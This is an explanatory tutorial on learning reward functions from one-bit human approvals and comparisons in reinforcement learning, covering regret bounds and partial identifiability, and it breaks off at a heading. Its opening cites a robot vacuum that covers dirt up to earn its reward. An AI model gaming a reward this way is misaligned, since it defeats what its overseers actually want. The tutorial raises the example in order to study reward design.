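# Learning from Binary Human Judgements of Behaviour Segments: What They Reveal about a Reward, and the Regret Bounds

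## What does it mean to learn from one-bit judgements of behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The reward defines the task, so somebody has to write it down, which is hard for many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Most people can tell whether the eggs came out well, but few could put a number on each movement of the arm. A written reward may also favour the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera registers no more dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up.

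The alternative is to let a person watch the behaviour and give one of two possible answers. The person either approves or rejects one stretch, or picks the better of two. The learner collects many such answers, infers a reward that would explain them, and then looks for behaviour that earns as much of the inferred reward as possible.

### The decision process

The usual model of such a task is the episodic Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some *state* and chooses an *action*. It then moves to the next state with *transition* probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Each state-action pair has a *reward* between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and the learner plays $K$ episodes. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state and step.

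Suppose a delivery robot has four steps to bring a parcel from a depot to a front door, so $H = 4$. It has six states: at the depot, at the first corner of the pavement, at the second corner, on the lawn, at the door with the parcel, and at the door without it. It has four actions: drive along the pavement, drive across the lawn, wait, and hand over the parcel. An action that doesn't apply in the robot's current state has no effect. The robot can reach the door in three moves along the pavement, passing both corners, or in two across the lawn, which it can enter only from the depot. The reward represents the customer's wishes and is 5 for the handover at the door, −2 for each move across the lawn, and 0 for everything else, so $r_{\max} = 5$. Every move succeeds in this example, but the transitions would be random if a pedestrian sometimes blocked the pavement.

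Six states and four actions make 24 state-action pairs, so the reward is a list of 24 numbers, one for each pair. The robot never observes any of these numbers. In general, $d$ stands for the number of reward parameters.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. The arithmetic below uses three trajectories. The robot that waits at the depot four times has a return of 0. The robot that crosses the lawn, hands over the parcel and then waits has a return of −2 − 2 + 5 + 0 = 1. The robot that keeps to the pavement and hands over the parcel at the last step has a return of 5, the highest possible. A *segment* is a consecutive stretch of a trajectory that a person judges as a unit. Du and colleagues cut each episode into $m$ segments of equal length and collect one label at the end of each. With $m = 2$, the first half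 of the lawn trajectory has a return of −4 and the second half has a return of 5, a difference that can't be seen from the total of 1.

### Two kinds of label

An *approval label* is one bit on a single segment, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. Writing $G(\tau)$ for the return of a segment $\tau$, Du and colleagues assume that

$$P(\text{approve } \tau) = \sigma\big(G(\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

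The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A *comparison label* is one bit that records which of two segments the person prefers, and the matching assumption is

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)\big).$$

For the three robot trajectories the formulas give these probabilities:

| Trajectory | Return | Approved | Preferred to waiting | Preferred to the lawn route |
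|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the depot | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Lawn route | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Pavement route | 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.982 |

The columns for approval and for preference over waiting match because waiting has a return of 0. Under this model, an approval label is a comparison with an imaginary segment whose return is also 0.

The sigmoid is steep near zero and flat far from it. Raising the return from 0 to 1 lifts the approval rate by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 5 to 6 lifts it by less than half a point. A person rejects about one trajectory in 149 at a return of 5 and about one in 404 at a return of 6, so a few dozen labels on each would almost certainly be all or nearly all approvals. This effect is called *saturation*. Du and colleagues note that where the curve is flat, the labels are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, and good actions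 become hard to tell from bad ones.

Comparisons saturate too, but as the difference between the two returns grows. Returns of 5 and 6 give the same 73 to 27 split as returns of 0 and 1. Returns of 0 and 5 give a nearly certain answer, which shows their order but very little about the size of the gap. Du and colleagues call the numerical counterpart of an approval label *sum feedback*. It does not saturate, because the learner receives the segment's return plus some noise, and one more unit of return always raises that number by one.

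One explanation for the randomness in the labels is that a single person wavers or errs when two options are close. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, instead interpret the probability as the fraction of users who prefer one option. They also allow curves other than the sigmoid. A *link function* is any curve that converts differences in value into probabilities, and theirs must rise from 0 to 1, treat the two options symmetrically and be steepest where the difference is zero.

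With the sigmoid as the link function, the comparison formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues state the model in its older form, where every option has a positive strength and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting the strength to $e^{G}$ recovers the sigmoid. The lawn route has strength $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and waiting has strength $e^0 = 1$, so the lawn route wins with probability $2.72/3.72 \approx 0.731$, as in the table.

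Both formulas make the strong assumption that a person's judgement depends on the segment only through the sum of its rewards. A person might instead judge how far the segment falls short of optimal behaviour. We call this shortfall the *segment regret*, which is different from the learner's regret defined below.

### Fitting a reward to labels

The return of a segment is linear in the unknown rewards. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the list of $d$ counts that records how often each state-action pair occurs in the segment, and let $\theta$ be a candidate list of $d$ rewards. The return under the candidate is then $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$, each count times its reward, added up. Predicting a yes-or-no label from a linear score passed through a sigmoid is logistic regression, one of the oldest tools in statistics, and the standard way to fit it is maximum likelihood: choose the $\theta$ under which the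 labels that actually came in were most probable. With $y_i^k = 1$ for an approval of segment $i$ in episode $k$ and 0 for a rejection, Du and colleagues minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\,y_i^k \log \sigma\big(\phi(\tau_i^k)^\top\theta\big) + (1-y_i^k)\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(\phi(\tau_i^k)^\top\theta\big)\Big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the first sum runs over the episodes so far. Each label adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave it. If the candidate puts the chance of approval at 0.993 and the person approves, the loss rises by 0.007; if the person rejects, it rises by 5. The last term, with a small positive $\lambda$, penalises large rewards.

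Leaving the penalty aside, a gradient step on one label changes $\theta$ in proportion to $(y - \sigma(\phi^\top\theta))\,\phi$, the difference between the label and the predicted approval rate, multiplied by the counts. If all 24 rewards start at zero, so that every predicted approval rate is one half, and a person approves the pavement route, the rewards for all four pairs on that route rise by the same amount. Each of the three stretches of pavement gains as much as the handover, because the label doesn't identify which step earned the approval. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. It eases as labels on other trajectories arrive. The lawn route shares only the handover with the pavement route, so if people approve the lawn route less often, the fit improves when the rewards for the lawn go down.

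Saturation also affects the fit. Suppose 100 people watch one trajectory and the only unknown is its return. Without the penalty, the best-fitting return is the logarithm of the ratio of approvals to rejections. With 73 approvals it is about 1.0, and a 74th would raise it by only 0.05. With 98 approvals it is 3.9, with 99 it is 4.6, and with 100 no finite value fits best, since a larger return always makes the labels a little more probable. The penalty, or a known cap on the size of the rewards, keeps the estimate finite but does not recover the information lost to saturation.

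For comparisons, the loss is the same except that the difference $\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)$ replaces the counts of a single segment. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses this form. Anything the two segments share cancels, so comparing the pavement route with the lawn route gives information about the lawn but not about the handover, which occurs once in each. The features in *Dueling RL* can be any known list of $d$ numbers that describes a whole trajectory, not just counts, so preferences need not break down into a reward for each step.

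### Regret, prediction error and sample complexity

Reward fitting is a means to good behaviour, and the yardstick for behaviour is *regret*. The *value* of a policy, $V^\pi$, is its expected return over an episode, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. If the learner follows policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, then

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^* - V^{\pi^k}\big).$$

Regret is the expected return lost by not having followed the best policy from the start. A robot that waits for 10 episodes, crosses the lawn for the next 20 and keeps to the pavement from then on has a regret of 10 × 5 + 20 × 4 = 130, which does not grow after that. With comparison labels, the learner runs two policies per round, and Pacchiano and colleagues count the average of their two shortfalls as the regret for that round.

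Regret measures lost return rather than lost approvals, and the policy with the highest expected return may not be the one people approve most often. Suppose one policy yields a return of 5 half the time and −4 otherwise, while another always yields 0.4. The first has the higher expected return, 0.5, but people would approve its trajectories only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the second. Du and colleagues aim to maximise expected return, and contrast this with earlier work on one-bit trajectory labels, which maximised the chance of approval.

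The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with $K$. Suppose a theorem guarantees that it stays below $20\sqrt{K}$. After 100 episodes the total is at most 200, an average of 2 per episode. After 10,000 episodes the average is at most 0.2, and after a million it is at most 0.02. In general, a bound of $C\sqrt{K}$ on the total is a bound of $C/\sqrt{K}$ on the average, which goes to zero. The learner's average return therefore approaches that of the best policy, even if total regret keeps rising. If regret instead grows in proportion to $K$, the learner has stopped improving before reaching the best policy. The robot that settles on the lawn route loses 4 in every episode, $4K$ in total, so its average loss stays at 4 however long it runs. A linear upper bound therefore doesn't show that a robot has learned anything. The worst return in the example is −4, so regret could not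 exceed $9K$ even if the robot ignored every label.

Prediction error, the usual measure of a fitted model, is a poor guide to regret. A reward model that assigns 3 to the pavement route, 2 to the lawn route and −1 to waiting gets every approval rate wrong, yet a robot choosing among the three still takes the pavement and loses nothing. More worryingly, a model can predict the labelled data as well as possible and still cause regret. This happens if the model matches the true rewards everywhere except that it assigns 4 to waiting at the second corner, and no labelled trajectory includes waiting there. A robot that plans with this model drives to the second corner, waits there for the last two steps and loses 5 in every episode.

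*Sample complexity* is the amount of data the learner needs before it can output a nearly optimal policy. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) counts a policy as $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A guarantee usually allows a small probability $\delta$ of failure, and is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that regret weights each comparison by how bad the options shown are, whereas sample complexity counts every comparison equally. The right choice depends on where the learning happens. Regret suits a robot that practises in a customer's garden, because every crossing of the lawn does damage. If the robot practises in a simulator, sample complexity is more suitable, because what matters is the labeller's time and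 the quality of the final policy.

A sample-complexity bound follows almost directly from a regret bound, because a policy picked at random from the $K$ policies has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024), on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bounds the shortfall for both numerical feedback and comparisons. The bound is the average regret plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ and is twice as large for comparisons. If regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of episodes. If a person judges $m$ segments in each episode, the number of labels is $m$ times the number of episodes.

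Converting in the other direction, from a PAC guarantee to a regret bound, loses more. A learner can explore until it has an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy and then keep using that policy, but its regret includes everything lost during exploration plus up to $\varepsilon$ for each later episode. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* shows that a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ becomes regret of order $T^{4/5}$ over $T$ steps. The same calculation for $1/\varepsilon^2$ gives $T^{2/3}$, which is still worse than $\sqrt{T}$. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, closed this gap for ordinary reinforcement learning with a stricter PAC guarantee that implies strong regret bounds.

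Regret bounds are useful for reward learning because they cover the whole chain from labels to behaviour. They give the assumptions under which the inferred reward leads to good policies, and how large the regret can be. Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of order $d\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms, for comparison labels. They assume that labels follow the sigmoid, that the score of a trajectory is linear in $d$ known features, that features and weights stay within known limits, and that the learner knows the transition probabilities. They also have a result for unknown transitions. Their bound treats as a constant a factor that measures how flat the sigmoid gets, which can be large. The inverse of the slope is 4 at a difference of zero and about 150 at a difference of 5.

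An upper bound describes what one algorithm achieves, while a *lower bound* is a loss that no algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems of a given kind. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* proves a lower bound that grows as the square root of the number of steps, even for a learner that receives a numerical reward after every action. The square-root growth would therefore remain if numerical rewards replaced the one-bit labels. If one-bit labels lead to a larger loss than numerical rewards, the difference is in the factor multiplying the square root, which depends on $H$, $m$, $d$ and $r_{\max}$.

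### Origins

The theory of learning from comparisons grew out of web search. A user's clicks on two interleaved rankings show which one the user prefers, but not how useful either one is. Yue and Joachims turned this into the "dueling bandits" problem and gave an algorithm whose regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the number of rounds. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, with no states or sequences. At the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues gave an algorithm for a finite list of options whose regret grows logarithmically, assuming the options have a consistent order. Preference-based reinforcement learning extended comparisons to sequences of actions, and Fürnkranz et al. (2012) set out a formal framework for it in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli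 had a simulated expert compare pairs of short snippets that began in the same state and were ten steps long in most of their tasks, reasoning that short demonstrations are easier to assess than whole solutions. The expert judged similarity to a target policy, not a sum of rewards. By 2017, when Christiano and colleagues brought the sigmoid model of comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, the field had many algorithms but hardly any guarantees. In 2021, Pacchiano and colleagues could still describe their regret bounds as among the first for trajectory preferences, and Du and colleagues gave the lower bound for one-bit approval of segments only in 2025.

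## What could unlimited judgements reveal about the reward?

Suppose that customers compare complete four-step episodes of the delivery robot and provide unlimited labels, so the learner can work out the exact probability of every answer. The learner still cannot distinguish the customers' reward from one in which each of the 24 numbers is higher by 1, because this change adds 4 to every return and leaves the differences between returns unchanged. A reward is *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well.

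### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce. For comparison labels, $f(R)$ lists the probability, for every pair of segments, that the first is preferred to the second. Rewards with the same $f(R)$ form a group. Unlimited data identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

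Whether this matters depends on the use of the reward. Let $g(R)$ be what the user wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if all members of a group give the same answer. Adding 1 to each of the robot's rewards is harmless for choosing a route, because every episode lasts four steps and the pavement stays the best choice. It is not harmless for working out what a delivery is worth to the customer, since the answer becomes 9 where it should be 5.

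Better processing of the data cannot reduce the ambiguity. Anything a program computes from the data is the same for all rewards in a group, so it is at least as ambiguous as the data.

Unlike in the robot example, trajectories in Skalse and colleagues' setting are infinitely long, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes each step count $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Another difference is that the reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the next state $s'$, which will matter when the environment changes.

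### Noisy comparisons

The model of a noisy comparison is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number $\beta$, the *inverse temperature*:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\big).$$

A large $\beta$ describes a person who rarely errs. The formulas in the previous section had $\beta = 1$.

If people compare trajectory fragments, meaning segments of any length, the labels settle the reward completely for every transition that can occur (Theorem 3.8 in Skalse and colleagues). Only impossible transitions remain open. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If people prefer the step with probability $P$, then

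$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, people prefer the handover to nothing 99.3 per cent of the time, so its reward is 5. They prefer a move across the lawn to nothing 11.9 per cent of the time, so its reward is −2.

An approval label needs no second segment, but it has the same formula as a comparison between a step and nothing, which is hard to imagine asking anyone to make. Comparing segments of different lengths can also isolate the reward for a step. For example, comparing two steps of waiting at the depot with one isolates the reward for waiting there.

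Comparisons of whole trajectories from the start leave more open. By Theorem 3.9 they determine the reward only up to *potential shaping*, apart from transitions that the agent can never reach. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and the number is 0 for terminal states, where the episode is over. Potential shaping replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

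Each reward increases by the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory, all but the first of these terms cancel, so the new return is $G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every return changes by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards from demonstrations, has a version for episodes of fixed length. In this version, the potential can differ from step to step and is 0 after the last step. Under the customers' reward, the four steps of the pavement route earn 0, 0, 0 and 5. If the potential is 3 for standing at the door with the parcel when the last step begins, and 0 otherwise, the four steps earn 0, 0, 3 and 2 instead. A robot that reaches the door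 by the pavement but fails to hand over the parcel earns 0, 0, 3 and −3, so its return is still 0.

Labels on whole trajectories therefore can't show whether the customer values the arrival or the handover. Neither can labels on the two halves of the episode, because the extra 3 is both added and subtracted within the second half. Approval labels on single steps can show it, because people would approve the arrival 95 per cent of the time under the reshaped reward and 50 per cent under the original. A learner that assumes the same 24 rewards at every step also rules out this reshaping, but it does so because of that assumption, not the labels.

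The labels leave nothing else undetermined. Noisy comparisons with one reference trajectory give the return of every other trajectory relative to it, so the returns under any two rewards that fit the labels must differ by a fixed amount $k$. If two trajectories reach the same state by the same moves and then continue differently, the returns under the two rewards differ by $k$ on both trajectories. The shared moves contribute equally to that difference, so the two continuations must also contribute equally. Their contribution therefore depends only on the state where they begin, and it is the potential.

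Potential shaping does not change regret. It lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, so each policy's shortfall $V^* - V^\pi$ stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal.

Even a learner that receives the exact numerical return of every trajectory cannot exclude shaping with a potential of 0 at the start (Theorem 3.7), so the ambiguity is not caused by using one-bit labels. If the learner knows the link function, it can recover those same returns from the log-odds of approval labels on whole trajectories. With unlimited data, approval labels are therefore as informative as numerical returns. Any advantage of sum feedback must come from providing the same information with less data, and saturation can make this difference large.

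### Why perfect answers reveal less

If a person always picks the segment with the higher return, the learner finds out only how the segments rank by return. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, worth 1, $b$ and 0, where $0 < b < 1$. The agent can either take B for certain or accept an even gamble between A and C, which is worth 0.5 on average.

| | $b = 0.9$ | $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | A over B over C | A over B over C |
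| Best choice | B for certain | The gamble |
| Loss from the other choice | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Noisy: A preferred to B | 0.525 | 0.711 |
| Noisy: B preferred to C | 0.711 | 0.525 |

Perfect answers are identical in the two cases, so a learner that has only the order cannot tell which case it is in. If it takes B with probability $p$, it loses $0.4(1-p)$ on average when $b = 0.9$ and $0.4p$ when $b = 0.1$. At least one of these losses is 0.2 or more for any $p$, so in one of the two cases its regret grows by at least 0.2 per episode, however many perfect comparisons of A, B and C it collects.

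The noisy labels separate the cases because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, so the error rate measures the gap. The learner doesn't need the exact link function to choose correctly here. It only needs to know that the same increasing function applies to all pairs. A stronger preference for B over C than for A over B then means that B is closer in value to A than to C, so $b$ exceeds 0.5 and B is the right choice.

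Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the form of the noise. If a person presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the options, their mistakes carry no information about the gap in value. If people mix up B and C because the two look alike on the screen, the learner will take them to be close in value. A later section covers the effects of a wrong model of the labeller.

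How precisely a perfect order determines the reward depends on the task. By Theorem 3.10, the order of all possible fragments never determines the reward's scale. In the worst case, it also can't rule out any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero. In some tasks, the order narrows the reward much further. For example, in a task with a single state and two actions worth 1 and $1+\gamma$, doing the first action twice ties with doing the second once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. For whole trajectories, Theorem 3.11 shows that the order leaves at least scale and potential shaping undetermined. The exact extent of this ambiguity is unsolved.

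An order is enough when every action has a certain outcome, as with the delivery robot, because the learner can pick the top-ranked trajectory. It is not enough when the agent has to weigh chances. One remedy is to ask about chances directly. In the example, one perfect answer to whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C settles the matter, and repeating the question with other odds would determine $b$. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical construction of utility. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over such lotteries determine the reward on reachable transitions up to scale and potential shaping (Theorem 3.12).

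The next table compares what these sources reveal about the reward with what is needed to find optimal behaviour in the environment the data came from. It assumes that $\beta$ is known where there is noise, and ignores transitions that the agent cannot make or reach.

| Source, with unlimited data | Left open | Enough for optimal behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start | Yes |
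| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starts | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Nothing | Yes |
| Perfect comparisons of fragments | Scale, and in some tasks more | Not always |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | At least scale and shaping | Not always |
| Perfect preferences over lotteries | Scale and shaping | Yes |

### A constant added to every step

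Theorem 3.8 relies on comparisons between segments of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on length to future work, but the equal-length case takes only a line of algebra. Let both segments in every comparison have $L$ steps, and let $r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c$ for every state and action. Then

$$G'(\tau_1) - G'(\tau_2) = \big(G(\tau_1) + cL\big) - \big(G(\tau_2) + cL\big) = G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2).$$

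The constant cancels, so no number of labels can reveal $c$.

For the robot, $c$ is also the only unknown left if people compare all possible two-step segments. Their answers determine the return of every such segment up to a common constant, which can be written as $2c$. The return from waiting twice in the same state then determines the reward for waiting there, up to $c$. The return from any other action followed by a wait determines the reward for that action, again up to $c$.

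Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for each step can change behaviour only if the agent controls the length of the episode. The expected return of a policy rises by $c$ times its expected number of steps. If every episode has four steps, all policies gain $4c$ and their ranking stays the same. But if the robot can switch itself off, which takes one step, earns 0 and ends the episode, then under the shifted reward a delivery by the pavement returns $5 + 4c$ and switching off at once returns $c$. With $c = -2$ these are −3 and −2, so the robot switches itself off at the depot. Its true return is then 0 instead of 5 in every episode, although its reward model fits every equal-length comparison perfectly. A positive constant favours long episodes.

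This is consistent with potential shaping. When episodes have a fixed length, adding $c$ to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of $-c$ times the number of steps left. If an episode can end early, the potential must be 0 wherever it ends, so a constant shift is no longer potential shaping.

Comparing segments of unequal length reveals the error. Under the true reward, people prefer the four-step delivery to the one-step shutdown 99.3 per cent of the time, but the model with $c = -2$ predicts 27 per cent.

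Approval labels reveal a constant shift in the reward even when all segments have the same length. If $c$ is added to the reward at each step, the predicted approval rate is $\sigma(G(\tau) + cL)$, which equals the observed rate $\sigma(G(\tau))$ only if $c = 0$. For example, people approve a segment of two waits half the time, but the model with $c = -2$ predicts that they approve it less than 2% of the time.

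The argument depends on knowing the link function, including the return at which people approve half the time. Suppose a person is stricter than the formula assumes by an unknown amount $t$, so that the approval rate is $\sigma(G(\tau) - t)$. The learner then cannot distinguish this strictness from a shift of $c = -t/L$ in the reward using only labels on $L$-step segments. If the person is equally strict about segments of two different lengths, labels on both give the learner two equations, which it can solve for the strictness and the shift.

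### Scale and noise

The inverse temperature $\beta$ appears in the formulas only as a multiplier of the reward. A customer with rewards of 5 and −2 and $\beta = 1$ therefore gives each answer with the same probability as a customer with rewards of 10 and −4 and $\beta = 0.5$. The second customer's preferences are twice as strong, but their answers are also twice as noisy. Labels determine the product $\beta R$, so the learner can recover $R$ only by assuming a value of $\beta$, or $\beta$ only by assuming the size of some reward.

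Setting $\beta = 1$, as Du and colleagues do, therefore defines one unit of reward as the amount that raises the log-odds of approval by 1. The cap $r_{\max}$ then measures how large the rewards can be relative to the labeller's noise, not how much anyone wants a parcel.

For a robot with one customer, the choice of unit doesn't change which policy is best, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return and shortfall by that constant. The unit does matter when the reward is weighed against something measured in other units, such as the cost of electricity, or when two customers want different things. If one customer's answers are less consistent, the learner can't tell whether that customer cares less or answers less carefully, and a compromise that adds up the two customers' rewards depends on which explanation is right.

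### A new environment

All of this assumes that the robot works in the environment where people judged it. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues covers the case where the transition probabilities change, and its result looks very damaging at first.

Suppose the robot tosses the parcel onto the porch, and that in training the parcel lands safely half the time and breaks half the time. The customer's reward is 4 for a safe landing and −2 for a broken parcel, so a toss is worth 1 on average. A second reward swaps these two values, and a toss is still worth 1. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both rewards in training. If the robot then gets a better arm that lands 90 per cent of tosses safely, the true value of a toss rises to 3.4, but its value under the second reward falls to −1.4.

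Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between possible next states $s'$ while keeping the average the same. By the theorem, redistribution can give an action any expected reward in the new environment wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. This is because the rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy only two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution, since two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

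The result applies to data that reflect only averages over next states. These include Q-functions, which give the expected return after each action, and anything computed from them, such as demonstrations generated by several standard models of an expert. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a very wide range of data sources is too ambiguous for transfer. That range does not include comparisons of what actually happened. Under the true reward, a person who watches one parcel land safely and another break prefers the first 99.8 per cent of the time, but the redistributed reward predicts the reverse.

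The theorem also depends on rewards that are defined over next states. If the reward depends only on state and action, as in Du and colleagues, a toss has a single reward and there is nothing to redistribute between its outcomes. This removes the ambiguity by assuming that a toss is worth the same with either arm. But if the customer cares whether the parcel breaks, the reward for a toss is 1 in training and should be 3.4 with the better arm.

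A reward learned from comparisons or approvals can fail in a new environment for two other reasons. First, the labels may not cover everything in it. If the new garden has a pond and the old one did not, no label covers driving into the pond, so the learned reward there depends on how the algorithm extrapolates. Second, equal-length comparisons leave a constant shift in the reward undetermined. The learned reward works as well as the true one when every episode lasts four steps, but the shift can change which behaviour scores best if the new environment adds a switch-off action that ends episodes early.

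### Limiting the worst loss

Under the test of Skalse and colleagues, the data are sufficient only if all rewards in the group give the same answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this ignores how much an agent would lose by acting on the wrong reward. In one of their examples, two rewards over three actions fit the data. The first gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them $1-\Delta$, 1 and 0. The best action differs, so the test fails. Yet an agent that always takes the first action loses nothing under the first reward and only $\Delta$ under the second, which hardly matters if $\Delta$ is 0.01.

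Their alternative starts from the *feasible set* $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards that fit the feedback. For each use they define a loss $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$, the cost of choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When the use is to find a good policy, the loss is the shortfall $V^* - V^\pi$. They then choose

$$x \in \arg\min_{x'} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x'),$$

the option whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. The size of that loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose. In the gamble example, with $b$ known to be 0.9 or 0.1, the rule tells the agent to take B half the time, and the worst loss is 0.2. Most existing methods pick any reward that fits and plan as if it were true, which risks 0.4.

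A robust choice need not be optimal for any reward that fits the data. Suppose the feasible set contains one reward that assigns three actions the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and another that assigns them 0, 1 and 0.5. The third action is best under neither reward, but it loses at most 0.5, whereas always taking the first or the second can lose 1. A planner will choose the third action only if its reward contradicts the data. Lazzati and Metelli know of no earlier work that looked for rewards outside the feasible set.

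Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses a narrower problem, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations and error-free comparisons of trajectories and of policies. It finds the largest and smallest differences in expected return that the feasible set allows, and reports the midpoint. They prove that if some reward strictly satisfies every constraint, the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

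In an illustrative experiment, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and these objects lie on a three-lane road. Rob-ReL estimates how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. That is half the error of about 1.64 possible with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set. But the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL's error bound shows this uncertainty, which a single fitted reward would not.

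The worst case can also be far-fetched. A learner with a credible prior over rewards could minimise the average loss instead, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because they assume no such prior.

### Why low regret needs less than the full reward

A learner that stays in one environment needs the reward only to rank the policies available there. Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that it can get the reward wrong in exactly the ways that leave the set of optimal actions in each state the same. For instance, the pavement route would still be the best if the reward for the handover were 0.5 or 500 and the penalty for a move across the lawn were 0.1 or 100.

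A learner that doesn't find the best policy also needs the reward model to rank the other policies correctly. A reward model might put the pavement route first but rank waiting at the depot above the lawn route, and a robot that follows the second-ranked policy would then lose 5 per episode instead of 4. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that these two changes, with a potential of 0 at the start, are exactly the ones that multiply all returns from a given starting state by the same positive factor.

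Small errors in the returns themselves are also tolerable. If every policy's estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, after adding the same constant to all the estimates, then the policy with the highest estimate loses at most $2\varepsilon$, because its estimate may be too high by $\varepsilon$ and the best policy's too low by $\varepsilon$. The robot's best trajectory, the pavement route, returns 5 and the next best returns 1. As long as each estimate is off by less than 2, the estimate for the pavement route stays above 3 and all the others stay below 3, so the robot loses nothing, even if it attributes the customer's feelings about the handover to the arrival at the door.

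## How does a learner turn one-bit labels on whole episodes into good behaviour?

The obvious method is to fit a reward to the labels collected so far, follow the policy with the highest estimated return, collect another label and refit. This can go wrong from the delivery robot's first episode. Suppose all 24 estimated rewards start at zero and the robot happens to cross the lawn first. Customers approve of that route 73 per cent of the time, so its estimated return settles near 1 as the robot repeats it. The fit spreads this 1 evenly over the route's four state-action pairs. The pavement route shares only the handover with it, so its estimated return is 0.25. The robot therefore crosses the lawn in every later episode and loses 4 each time, although its reward model predicts the labels it collects very well.

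Algorithms with regret guarantees also calculate how uncertain each estimate is, and use the uncertainty to decide what to try next.

### The loop

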